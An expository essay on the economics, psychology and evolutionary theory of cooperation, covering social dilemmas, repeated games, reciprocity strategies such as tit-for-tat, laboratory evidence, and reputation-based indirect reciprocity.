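# Why agents cooperate: self-interest, reputation and concern for others

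## Cooperation, payoffs and motives

Cooperation is behaviour in which an agent accepts a loss or gives up a gain, and another agent or a group benefits. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm, a state or a computer program. For example, people give blood, pay taxes they could evade and cover shifts for colleagues. Biologists, economists, psychologists and philosophers have long asked why agents cooperate, since one that took the benefits without contributing would seem certain to do better. Computer scientists face the same problem when they train several artificial agents in a shared environment.

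Some agents cooperate because they expect repayment, others because they want to protect a reputation, care what happens to the recipient, or hold to a rule. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, the biologist Martin Nowak (2026) describes cooperation as accepting a loss so that someone else benefits, and observes that natural selection works against it unless some mechanism gives cooperators an advantage. All four explanations have to overcome this difficulty.

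### Social dilemmas

The difficulty is sharpest in a social dilemma. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *Social Dilemmas* (1980), a review of the early experiments, defined this as a situation in which each individual gets a higher payoff for defecting (not cooperating) whatever the others do, but all get a lower payoff if all defect than if all cooperate. One of his examples comes from Eugene, Oregon, where residents were asked to walk or cycle during pollution alerts. A single car adds almost nothing to the smog, so each resident was better off driving, and anyone who cycled breathed the drivers' exhaust. Yet all of them would have preferred a day on which everybody cycled to a day on which everybody drove.

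Dawes's definition compares each person's payoff only with what that same person would get otherwise. We can therefore establish that the dilemma exists without weighing a driver's convenience against the harm to a cyclist's lungs.

Self-interest does not always produce a dilemma. Dawes contrasts the overgrazed common pasture, where each animal a herdsman adds harms the others more than it benefits him, with Adam Smith's butcher and baker, whose pursuit of profit feeds their customers. Nowak uses the term "dilemma" more broadly than Dawes, including "relaxed" dilemmas such as games in which each player does best by matching the other's choice, and treats the prisoner's dilemma as the strictest case.

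### The donation game

The donation game is a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates bears a cost c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. A player who defects does neither. The table below shows the payoffs when c = 1 and b = 3, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
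|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating brings 3 − 1 = 2 and defecting brings 3. If the other player defects, cooperating brings −1 and defecting brings 0. Either way, defecting brings 1 more because it avoids the cost of cooperating. Game theorists call a choice dominant when, like defection here, it is best whatever the other player does. A player who wants only the highest payoff therefore has no reason to cooperate, even if certain that the other player will.

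If both players reason this way, each gets 0, although both could have had 2. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Dawes calls an equilibrium like this one "deficient" because every player would prefer another possible outcome.

The name "prisoner's dilemma" comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Whatever the other does, each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, but both would fare better if both kept silent than if both confessed. The general version requires only that exploiting a cooperator gives the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. Here the payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1. The donation game is simpler because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by the same amount whatever the other player does, so two numbers,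 b and c, describe it completely.

### The public goods game

Many dilemmas involve more than two people. A public good is something that every member of a group can enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for it, such as clean air or street lighting. Experimenters study the problem with the public goods game. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran in Zurich, each of four players received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, contributors or not. A player's payoff was therefore

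20 − own contribution + 0.4 × the group's total contributions.

The figure 0.4 is the marginal per capita return, the amount that each member gets back for one more unit contributed. A player who puts in a token gives up 1 and recovers 0.4, a net loss of 0.6. The group as a whole gains, because the four returns add up to 1.6. The dilemma depends on exactly these two facts: the return to one player is less than 1, and the return to the whole group is more than 1. If each player either contributes everything or keeps everything, the payoffs are these:

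| Number contributing all 20 tokens | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each non-contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

A free rider is an agent that benefits from others' cooperation without contributing. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute, the free rider ends with 44 tokens and the others with 24 each. From any row of the table, a contributor who switches to keeping everything gains 12 tokens, so contributing nothing is the dominant choice. Yet each player gets only 20 tokens when all four keep everything, compared with 32 when all four contribute.

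The same reasoning applies in larger groups. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* used a return of 0.3 in groups of 10 and of 100. In the group of 100, giving one token produces 30 tokens of benefit in total, but the giver still gets back only 0.3.

Dawes cites a proof by Hamburger that group games with this kind of payoff are equivalent to playing the same two-person dilemma against each of the other members at once. In the four-player example, contributing all 20 tokens leaves a player 12 tokens worse off and gives each of the other three 8. This is equivalent to playing three donation games with c = 4 and b = 8, with a single choice that applies to all of them.

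When two people meet repeatedly, all the harm from defection falls on one person, who knows who caused it and can respond in the next round. In a group, the harm is spread out and the free rider may be anonymous. Dawes points out that a member of a larger group cannot use their own choices to shape one particular person's behaviour.

### Material payoffs and utility

The numbers in both tables are material payoffs, meaning what an agent receives from the game itself, in money, points or some other measure, before any concern for others is counted. Utility is what the agent aims for when choosing, and it may include much more. Dawes observes that many people would not rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, and that most take the trouble to vote although one ballot almost never decides an election. These people choose the smaller material payoff, so something besides material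 payoff must be guiding them.

A situation can therefore be a dilemma in material payoffs but not for the people in it. For example, a player in the donation game might value each unit the other receives as much as half a unit of their own. By cooperating, this player gives up 1 unit and brings about something worth 1.5 to them, so they do better by cooperating whatever the other does. In *Social Preferences*, a review of the economic literature, Fehr and Charness (2023) write the preferences of a player with social preferences as Uᵢ(πᵢ, πⱼ), where πᵢ and πⱼ are the material payoffs of players i and j. Such a player does not simply maximise πᵢ, because πⱼ also counts. Experimenters can fix the material payoffs but not the preferences. Fehr and Charness therefore note that laboratory "games" are not strictly games in the theorist's sense, because a full description of a game includes the players'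 preferences, which the experimenter is trying to discover.

An agent is self-regarding if it values only its own material payoff, now and later. It may therefore accept a loss today for a larger gain next week. An agent is other-regarding if it gives weight to other agents' material payoffs or intentions. This weight can be negative, so Fehr and Charness include people who give up money to hurt someone as well as those who give it up to help. They conclude from experiments that purely self-interested people are a minority.

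Dawes seems right that the familiar objection that all behaviour is selfish, because people always do what they most want to do, is beside the point. If "selfish" covers every preference, including wanting a stranger to eat, the word no longer distinguishes people who give from people who keep what they have. Whether a group facing a social dilemma will cooperate still depends on that difference.

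### Three questions about altruism

People who discuss altruism often confuse an act's effects, the agent's motive for it, and the reason the agent has that motive. Researchers in different fields use the word "altruism" to answer different questions.

Economists often define altruism only by the effect of the act. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *The nature of human altruism*, use this behavioural definition, under which any costly act that confers an economic benefit on someone else is altruistic. A donor who gives to impress a client meets the definition, as does one who gives out of pity. Some researchers add that the agent must have no foreseeable way of recovering the cost. This excludes the first donor, but the definition still covers only the act and its circumstances, not the agent's motives.

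Philosophers usually define altruism by its motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, which Doris, Stich and colleagues revised in 2025, bases its account on the difference between instrumental and ultimate desires. Wanting a neighbour to prosper is an instrumental desire if the aim is to borrow money from them, and an ultimate desire if there is no further aim. Psychological egoism is the claim that all ultimate desires are self-interested. Its opponents hold that people sometimes have an ultimate desire for another person's well-being.

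Both sides could be wrong, because some ultimate desires fit neither description. A person may want to do their duty, or to obey God's commandments, without wanting it for their own advantage or for anyone else's good. So evidence that an act was not self-interested does not show that the agent cared about the recipient.

Evolutionary biologists use "altruism" in another sense, for behaviour that lowers an organism's own fitness (roughly, its number of descendants) and raises that of others. Even organisms without minds can be altruistic in this sense, and a caring motive doesn't make behaviour altruistic. In an example the encyclopedia takes from Sober and Wilson, natural selection may well have given parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare because it helped the parents' genes to spread. Parents who act on this desire typically increase their own fitness, so their behaviour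 is typically not altruistic in the biologist's sense.

For artificial agents, training takes the place of evolution in explaining behaviour. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that scores the results. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes, often by giving each possible action a probability. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy over many trials, so that actions which led to more reward become more likely and the total reward over time goes up. If two such agents play the donation game, each with its own payoff as its only reward and no memory of earlier rounds, the adjustments push both towards defection, because defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other agent does. The reward explains how the policy came about, but not whether the trained agent has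 anything like a desire, or whether any such desire is for reward.

Animals, too, learn from reward, and philosophers disagree about what this means for altruism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Piccinini and Schulz argue that such learning can produce new desires as well as new behaviour, including ultimate desires for another's good. They call these desires "non-classically" altruistic, because the organism has them only because it has benefited from them. On the more usual account, whether a desire is altruistic depends only on what it is for, not on how the organism acquired it.

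### One act, four motives

Suppose Anna pays 1 so that Ben receives 3. Her act is altruistic by the behavioural definition, but someone who sees only the transfer cannot tell which of at least four motives lay behind it. Fehr and Fischbacher say this is almost always the case in everyday life, which is why most of what researchers know about motives comes from the laboratory. There they can change one feature of the situation at a time and see whether people stop helping.

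| Anna's motive | What she is after | Change that removes the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected repayment | A later favour from Ben | She and Ben will never deal with each other again |
| Reputation | Better treatment from people who learn of her choice | Nobody can learn what she chose |
| Care for the recipient | Ben's gain | Her payment no longer benefits Ben |
| Adherence to a rule | Doing what the rule requires | None of these, unless the rule makes an exception for it |

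The changes work only if Anna knows about them, since a motive depends on what she believes. They also have to be combined, because if she will never meet Ben again but her friends are watching, reputation is still a possible reason. Fehr and Charness explain that experimenters therefore favour encounters that are both one-shot and anonymous, which rule out both repayment and reputation. Fehr and Gächter came close to this by reshuffling 24 participants into new groups of four every round and never revealing who was in a group with whom. In a further version, they made sure that no two participants met more than once. Some designs that Fehr and Fischbacher review hide each person's choice even from the experimenter. But Fehr and Charness acknowledge that a meeting without names, history or future may leave out much of what matters in ordinary social relations.

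Separating care from rule-following is harder. Suppose the experimenter takes Anna's 1 as before but gives Ben nothing. If she still gives up the 1, concern for Ben's payoff cannot be her reason. If she stops, care is a natural explanation, but so is a rule such as "help when it does some good", which no longer applies. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs some idea of the rule's content and a case in which the rule and the recipient's interest favour different choices.

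Anna may also help to feel pleased with herself or to avoid feeling guilty. Secrecy doesn't remove this motive, because she always knows what she chose. Egoists have relied heavily on this possibility, and psychologists have had to design separate tests for it.

Real people may well have several of these motives at once, so removing one will often reduce helping without ending it. Fehr and Fischbacher describe an experiment in which only half the participants could build up a reputation. Those who could helped in 74% of cases, and those who could not helped in 37%. Concern for reputation therefore accounts for about half of the helping in the first group. Recipients could not repay the donors, so the 37% must have had some other source. Fehr and Fischbacher attribute it to a willingness to reward people who had been generous to others, but we cannot tell from the percentages alone whether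 the donors cared about those people or were following a rule about what generous people deserve.

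## Repeated dealings between self-interested agents

Anna can have a good reason to help Ben even if she cares nothing for him, as long as they are likely to meet again and his later behaviour depends on hers. Direct reciprocity means deciding whether to cooperate with a partner based on how that partner has behaved. Suppose that Anna and Ben play the donation game repeatedly, and that after each round they play another with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability. Both are self-regarding. Within any single round, defecting still brings a player 1 more than cooperating, but it may now reduce the player's payoff in later rounds.

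### Permanent retaliation

Suppose Ben cooperates until Anna defects, and then defects in every remaining round. Game theorists call this strategy Grim. If Anna always cooperates, she gets b − c = 2 in the first round. She gets another 2 if there is a second round, which has probability δ, another 2 if there is a third, which has probability δ², and so on. Her expected total is

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

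If she defects in the first round, she gets b = 3. Ben never helps her again, so she can do no better than defect as well, and she gets 0 from then on. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when 2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3. The same steps work for any cost and benefit:

(b − c) / (1 − δ) ≥ b, so b − c ≥ b − δb, so δ ≥ c/b.

Anna gains nothing by waiting to defect later, because she faces the same comparison in every round that she and Ben reach without a defection. Ben's threat is also credible, because once one of them has defected, each expects the other to defect in every later round, and defecting is then the best reply.

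The condition is easy to meet when help benefits the recipient much more than it burdens the helper. With b = 3, δ must be at least 1/3, and a game with δ = 1/3 lasts only 1.5 rounds on average. If b were 1.5, δ would have to be at least 2/3, which gives an average of three rounds. Impatience also makes the condition harder to meet, since a player who gives less weight to later payoffs behaves as if δ were lower.

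### Tit-for-tat and mistakes

A player who uses tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous one. If Anna defects once against tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating, she gains 1 in that round but loses 3 in the next, when she gets −1 instead of 2. She does at least as well by continuing to cooperate if 3δ ≥ 1, so the threshold is again one third.

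Grim and tit-for-tat respond differently to mistakes. If both players use Grim and one defects by accident, both get 0 for the rest of the game. If both use tit-for-tat, they take turns defecting after the accident, so each gets 3 in one round and −1 in the next. This averages 1 per round, half of what they got before. A second accident may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection.

If Anna expects Ben to play tit-for-tat, she can stop the feud by overlooking his accidental defection, which would return both of them to 2 per round. Whenever δ is above one third, this gives her a higher payoff than retaliating, so it is against her interest to retaliate as tit-for-tat requires. Some variants avoid this problem by forgiving a share of defections at random, but a player who forgives too often can be exploited. If Ben forgives with probability f, a defection gains Anna 1 and loses her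 3δ(1 − f) on average. With δ = 0.9, he can forgive up to about 63% of her defections before she does better by defecting.

### The folk theorem

Grim and tit-for-tat are only two of infinitely many strategies. According to the folk theorem, a general result in game theory, if a pattern of play gives every player more, on average, than that player could secure alone, then some equilibrium produces it, provided the players are patient enough and the game is likely enough to continue.

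In the donation game, each player can get at least 0 by always defecting, so the theorem covers very unequal arrangements as well as full cooperation. Suppose Anna helps in every round and Ben only in every second round. Anna then averages 0.5 per round and Ben 2.5. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection, Anna still does better by accepting it.

Permanent defection is an equilibrium too, whatever the value of δ, because nobody gains by helping a partner who will never help back. So the theorem allows for cooperation but does not predict it. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018), a survey of the experiments, quotes the economist Jean Tirole's description of these many equilibria as "an embarrassment of riches".

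One way to narrow the possibilities is to ask how confident Anna must be in Ben. Suppose she thinks that he plays Grim with probability p and otherwise always defects. If she plays Grim herself, she gets 2 / (1 − δ) when he cooperates and −1 when he does not. If she always defects, she gets 3 or 0. Playing Grim is at least as good when

p ≥ (1 − δ) / 2δ.

At δ = 1/3, cooperating is worthwhile for her only if she is certain that he will cooperate too. At δ = 1/2 a 50% chance is enough, and at δ = 0.9 a chance of about 6% is enough. Game theorists call cooperation risk-dominant when it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, so here it is risk-dominant from δ = 1/2 upwards.

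### A known last round

Now suppose Anna and Ben know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 there are no later rounds to consider, so both defect. In round 99 they know that both will defect in the next round whatever they do, so again they have no reason to cooperate. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to round 98 and so on back to the first. Each player ends with 0, although each could have had 200.

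Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, found this result disturbing because people in experiments commonly cooperated for at least part of such games. They showed that a small doubt about the other player can restore cooperation between self-interested players. Suppose Ben thinks there is a small probability q that Anna can only play tit-for-tat, when in fact she is self-interested and free to do as she likes.

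If Anna departs from tit-for-tat, she removes Ben's doubt. Backward induction then applies and both get 0 from the next round on, so the most she can gain by departing is a single payoff of 3. Ben can cooperate until she defects and then defect for good. He then gets 2 in each of the n remaining rounds if she really is the tit-for-tat player and loses at most 1 if she is not, so his expected payoff is at least 2qn − 1, which is large when many rounds remain. Anna knows this, so she imitates tit-for-tat to share in the cooperation.

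With the payoffs used here, the proof by Kreps and colleagues implies that Anna is certain to imitate tit-for-tat while more than 5/q + 2 rounds remain. If q is 10%, this threshold is 52 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds she does so for at least the first 948. The threshold does not depend on the length of the game, so at this q the proof does not cover a ten-round game, although Kreps and colleagues stress that their bounds are loose.

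Even if Ben knows that Anna is self-interested, she still imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving him, as long as she isn't sure that he knows. He acts deceived because he benefits from it. The kind of doubt also matters. If Ben only suspects that Anna enjoys mutual cooperation for its own sake, and nobody doubts that he is self-interested, both defect throughout. If each suspects this of the other, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

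Uncertainty about the ending can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the number, knows that the others know it, and so on. Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model directly in the laboratory and concluded in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that it appeared to predict behaviour well.

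### Axelrod's tournaments

Equilibrium theory does not specify which strategy to use against a mixture of unknown opponents. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and played every program against every other. Anatol Rapoport's program, tit-for-tat, won the first tournament against 13 other entries and then a second with 63 strategies. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it never defects first, retaliates, forgives, does not try to outscore its opponent, and is simple.

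In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues restored the surviving code and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's more elaborate variant, which could escape cycles of retaliation, won 31%, so with different random numbers Axelrod might well have announced a different winner. The field also suited tit-for-tat, because entrants knew the result of the first tournament and many wrote programs that would cooperate well with it. The average program cooperated 75% of the time. When the researchers reversed 1% of moves at random, Borufsen's program overtook tit-for-tat but ranked only tenth. In a field of 272 strategies, most of the leaders were produced by automated training rather than designed by a person, and these appeared to exploit weaker opponents.

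Axelrod also ran an evolutionary simulation, in which successful strategies became more common. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, attributed the success of cooperation in that simulation to the limited set of strategies Axelrod had allowed. In Nachbar's own simulations, which kept the incentive to defect near the end of the game, partial cooperation could flourish for long periods, but defectors eventually exploited and eliminated it.

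### Extortion

Tit-for-tat repays every favour in full, but Press and Dyson (2012) found in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a player can do better by repaying less. They described "zero-determinant" strategies, which let one player force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Some of these strategies are extortionate, because they guarantee their user a larger share of the gains.

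An extortionate strategy in the donation game can be simple. Suppose Anna helps with probability 0.6 after a round in which Ben helped, and never helps after a round in which he didn't. Each time Ben helps, he loses 1 and can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 in return, a net gain of 0.8. Anna receives 3 and can expect to lose 0.6, a net gain of 2.4. In a long game she averages three times as much as he does, and he could not change that ratio by remembering more rounds. If he cares only about his own payoff and takes her strategy as fixed, his best reply is to help in every round. A learning algorithm that adjusts towards a higher score would also move towards helping in every round.

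Ben's only alternative is to stop helping, which brings both of them down to 0, in the hope that Anna will offer better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Refusal works only if Anna notices and can change her strategy.

Extortion also does badly against itself. If both players return only 60% of the help they receive, cooperation dies out and both end up with 0, while two tit-for-tat players get 2 each in every round. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that zero-determinant strategies are evolutionarily unstable. Players using them could gain an advantage by recognising one another, but only briefly, because opponents would evolve to counteract the recognition. Knight and colleagues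 added a set of zero-determinant strategies to Axelrod's field, and these were scattered through the ranking. The overall winner was a generous zero-determinant strategy that cooperated in 93% of its moves.

### What people do in repeated games

Laboratory experiments usually make the future uncertain by giving the game a chance of ending after each round, and participants know the probability. For their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. Participants gained experience by playing one repeated game after another, changing partners between games. The table gives the survey's estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round when the payoffs are equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1, based on a statistical model fitted to all the experiments together. The second column is calculated from the formula for p above.

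| Continuation probability δ | Confidence in partner needed | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | Cooperating never pays | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 6% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to δ, and about half of them cooperate even when self-interest gives them no reason to. With experience, the difference in cooperation rates between short and long horizons grows from 13 percentage points to 61. People seem to learn what repetition is worth to them, as the self-interested account would lead us to expect. That account does not explain the 20% who still cooperate at δ = 0.105 in their fifteenth game.

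Across all payoffs, 49% of people cooperated at the start of their seventh game when cooperation could be an equilibrium, and 14% when it could not. Risk dominance was a somewhat better predictor, as 56% cooperated when cooperation was risk dominant and 16% when it was not. Neither condition guarantees cooperation. In one experiment with δ = 0.75, the loss from cooperating with a defector was eight times the gain from mutual cooperation, and very few people cooperated even though cooperation was an equilibrium. Fear of being the only one to cooperate seems to matter. People were also 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so.

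Researchers identify people's strategies either by asking participants to specify one in advance or by estimating which strategies best fit their choices. Always defecting, Grim and tit-for-tat together accounted for most of the strategies in 15 of the 17 treatments that Dal Bó and Fréchette compare. The mix of strategies changes with the payoffs. In one experiment with δ = 0.75, an estimated 64% of participants always defected when b was 1.5 times c, but only 30% when b was twice c. Always cooperating was rare, so most of those who cooperated were prepared to punish defection.

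Participants' beliefs about each other are harder to observe, but *Identifying level-$k$ reasoning in repeated games* (2026) measures them directly. Its participants played 25 repeated games with δ = 0.75, choosing among ten strategies and reporting which ones they expected others to use.

Concern for others does not seem to explain who cooperates in these games. The survey describes an experiment by Dreber and colleagues in which people who gave more money to a stranger in a separate task cooperated more than others only when cooperation could not be an equilibrium. Most players said their main aim was to earn the most points in the long run.

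### Where direct reciprocity weakens

If agents cooperate only because they expect to be repaid later, they should stop when no rounds remain. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, found more cooperation in games that ended at random than in games of the same expected length with a fixed end. Reuben and Suetens let players make separate choices depending on whether the current round was the last. Players were more likely to defect in the last round, and few cooperated in it even when they knew that their partner was cooperating. This suggests that most of the earlier cooperation was meant to secure cooperation in later rounds.

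Players also have to see a defection before they can respond to it. Matsushima and Toyama gave each player a private and sometimes false signal of what the other had done. In the first round, 78% of players cooperated when the signals were right 90% of the time, but only 44% did when they were right 60% of the time. The lower figure is about what Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect if the players met only once. Moderate errors reduce cooperation less, partly because people adapt to them. When both players can see the same unreliable signals, many wait for two or three signals of defection before retaliating, or return to cooperating after punishing the other player for a while.

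Accidental failures to contribute make cooperation harder to sustain in large groups. In the four-person public goods game, a free rider gains 12 tokens at once and loses 12 in every later round if the others stop contributing for good. This threat can sustain full contributions when δ is at least one half. But one person's failure then ends contributions from everyone, including those who did nothing wrong. If each member fails to contribute by accident in 1% of rounds, at least one member fails in about 4% of rounds in a group of four and about 63% in a group of 100. With milder punishments, cooperation would survive more accidents, but each member would have less reason to contribute. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, emphasises that cooperation in large populations depends on how people interact and what they know about each other, as well as on which rewards and punishments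 are feasible.

Strangers who change partners every round cannot retaliate against the person who wronged them. In theory a small community can still cooperate if anyone who meets a defector starts defecting against everybody, because people won't start defecting if they expect it to spread back to them. Duffy and Ochs tested this with anonymous groups of 6 and 14, with a 0.9 probability of playing another round. After a little experience, people cooperated about as often as they would in a single meeting, and far less than people who kept the same partner. Camera and Casari found more cooperation in groups of four, but with payoffs so favourable that many people would have cooperated even in a single encounter. In Duffy and Ochs's experiment, cooperation rose significantly when players learned the average payoff from their new partner's previous match, but not when they learned only the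 partner's last action.

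## Reputation and the choice of partners

When strangers meet only once, the one who was helped cannot return the help later, but a third person can. Suppose Anna helps Ben, whom she will never meet again, and Carla sees it. Carla may later help Anna because of what she saw, even though she owes Anna nothing. Researchers call it indirect reciprocity when people decide whether to cooperate with someone based on how that person has treated others.

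Cooperation based on reputation differs from "paying it forward", in which a person who has received help goes on to help a stranger. The original helper gets nothing back, and theorists do not expect such chains to last. Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2016) tested this in large groups over many rounds and found that the cooperation was short-lived (*Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity*).

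### How much people must know about each other

Indirect reciprocity works only if people often know how a stranger has behaved. Consider a large population in which nobody meets the same partner twice, and both players in each meeting choose whether to help. Discriminators help unless they know that the other player is a defector. Everyone else always defects. Let q be the probability that a player knows a partner's record. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the average payoffs to the row player:

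| | Partner discriminates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Discriminate** | b − c = 2 | −c(1 − q) = −(1 − q) |
| **Always defect** | b(1 − q) = 3(1 − q) | 0 |

Two discriminators always help each other. A defector gets help only from discriminators who do not know his record, and so with probability 1 − q. If almost everyone discriminates, defecting pays less than discriminating when

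b(1 − q) < b − c, so bq > c, so q > c/b.

With c = 1 and b = 3, players must know their partners' records more than a third of the time for cooperation to last. Direct reciprocity has the same threshold, but there it applies to the chance of meeting the same partner again.

Universal defection is stable too, because a lone discriminator loses 1 whenever she fails to recognise a defector. Discriminators do better than defectors only when they make up more than (1 − q)/(2q) of the population. This threshold is 50% when q = 1/2 and about 6% when q = 0.9.

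A good record is worth little to someone who will rarely need help. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) analysed a model in which each player is either the donor or the recipient in each round. They found that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c) / (bq − c). For the payoffs used here, the threshold is two rounds if everybody knows everybody's record, and five if people know only half of the records.

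### Image scoring and its flaw

In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, each player has an image score that starts at 0, rises by 1 when the player helps and falls by 1 when the player refuses. Each player also has a threshold, and helps anyone whose score is at least that high. There were 100 players, who left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and recipients gained ten times what helpers lost. Players took part in 2.5 interactions on average, so direct repayment was almost impossible. After 166 generations, every player had a threshold of 0, so they all helped newcomers and refused only players who had refused more often than they had helped.

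When Nowak and Sigmund added occasional mutations, cooperation rose and fell in cycles. In a population where everyone helps, players who never check scores do as well as those who do, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once they are common, defectors can exploit them until discriminators take over again.

Cooperation was also harder to sustain in larger groups. When about ten randomly chosen players saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population over time in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Players had the same number of interactions in all three cases, but in the larger groups a smaller share of the population saw each one.

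Image scoring is flawed because a player who refuses to help a defector loses a point, just like a player who refuses to help someone generous. Suppose people judge each other only by their most recent choice. Ben has just refused to help someone, and Anna must decide whether to help him. Carla will then decide whether to help Anna. Anna saves 1 by refusing Ben. But if Carla knows about the refusal, which has probability q, she will withhold help worth 3, so Anna loses 3q on average by refusing. A self-regarding Anna therefore does better by helping Ben whenever q is above one third.

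Reputation is supposed to work when people know enough about each other for a good record to be worth having. But when they know that much, turning a defector away can damage a person's own record. If Anna refuses Ben, who has defected, she gets a bad record. Carla may then refuse Anna and get a bad record too.

Accidents can start the same chain. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* explains that later theorists found image scoring could not keep cooperation stable once players sometimes failed to help when they meant to.

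### Standing and the leading eight

Robert Sugden had already proposed a rule that avoids this problem. Everyone begins in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone who is in good standing. To apply the rule, Carla needs to know whether the person Anna refused was in good standing, which researchers call second-order information. A stricter rule, stern judging, also treats helping someone in bad standing as bad.

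The table shows Anna's payoff in the example under each rule if all three players know everything that has happened. Each payoff is what she gains from any help Carla gives her, minus what she loses if she helps Ben.

| How Carla judges Anna | Anna refuses Ben | Anna helps Ben | Anna's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Bad, gets 0 | Good, gets −1 + 3 = 2 | Help |
| Standing | Good, gets 3 | Good, gets −1 + 3 = 2 | Refuse |
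| Stern judging | Good, gets 3 | Bad, gets −1 | Refuse |

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules of this kind. In their model everyone has either a good or a bad reputation, and everyone agrees on who has which. A social norm combines an action rule, which determines whether a donor helps, with an assessment rule, which determines the donor's new reputation. Both rules can depend on the reputations of donor and recipient, and the assessment rule can also depend on what the donor did. This allows 16 action rules and 256 assessment rules, or 4,096 combinations. Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight combinations, known as the "leading eight", that produce almost full cooperation when errors are rare and under which no small minority can gain by acting differently.

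Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list four principles that all eight share:

- Good people help other good people and keep their good reputation by doing so.
- Anyone who refuses to help a good person becomes bad.
- A good person can refuse to help a bad one and remain good.
- A bad person becomes good again by helping a good one.

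The last two principles stop one mistake from giving other people bad reputations. If Anna fails to help a good person by mistake, she becomes bad, but the next donor can refuse her without becoming bad too. She becomes good again as soon as she helps a good person. The eight norms differ in how they judge dealings between two bad people, and in how they judge a good person who helps a bad one. Four of them approve of the good person for giving that help, and four disapprove.

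### Mistakes and disagreements

Observers sometimes get a reputation wrong. Suppose that, with probability μ, they all assign the opposite of the reputation that the norm calls for. A donor who helps a good person then becomes good with probability 1 − μ, and one who refuses becomes good with probability μ. Helping therefore raises the chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2μ. Under stern judging and a simple version of standing, Glynatsi and colleagues show that a good reputation is worth b, the value of one extra act of help. Helping is in the donor's interest when

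(1 − 2μ)b > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation is stable as long as observers are wrong less than a third of the time. Other errors make the condition stricter. If donors who mean to help fail with probability e, and observers mistake a refusal for help with probability ε, the condition becomes

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − ε)].

When each of the three errors occurs 10% of the time, the recipient must gain about 1.5 times what the helper gives up. At 20%, the recipient must gain about 2.6 times what the helper gives up, and the game used here still meets that requirement.

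In these calculations, all observers make the same mistakes. Cooperation is harder to sustain when they disagree. Suppose Carla did not see Ben refuse to help and still thinks well of him. When Anna refuses to help Ben, Carla judges her bad, while observers who saw Ben's refusal judge her good. If Carla then refuses to help Anna, those observers think worse of Carla. Because Carla missed one event, people now disagree about three reputations. Image scoring avoids this problem because Carla can judge Anna's refusal without any opinion of Ben.

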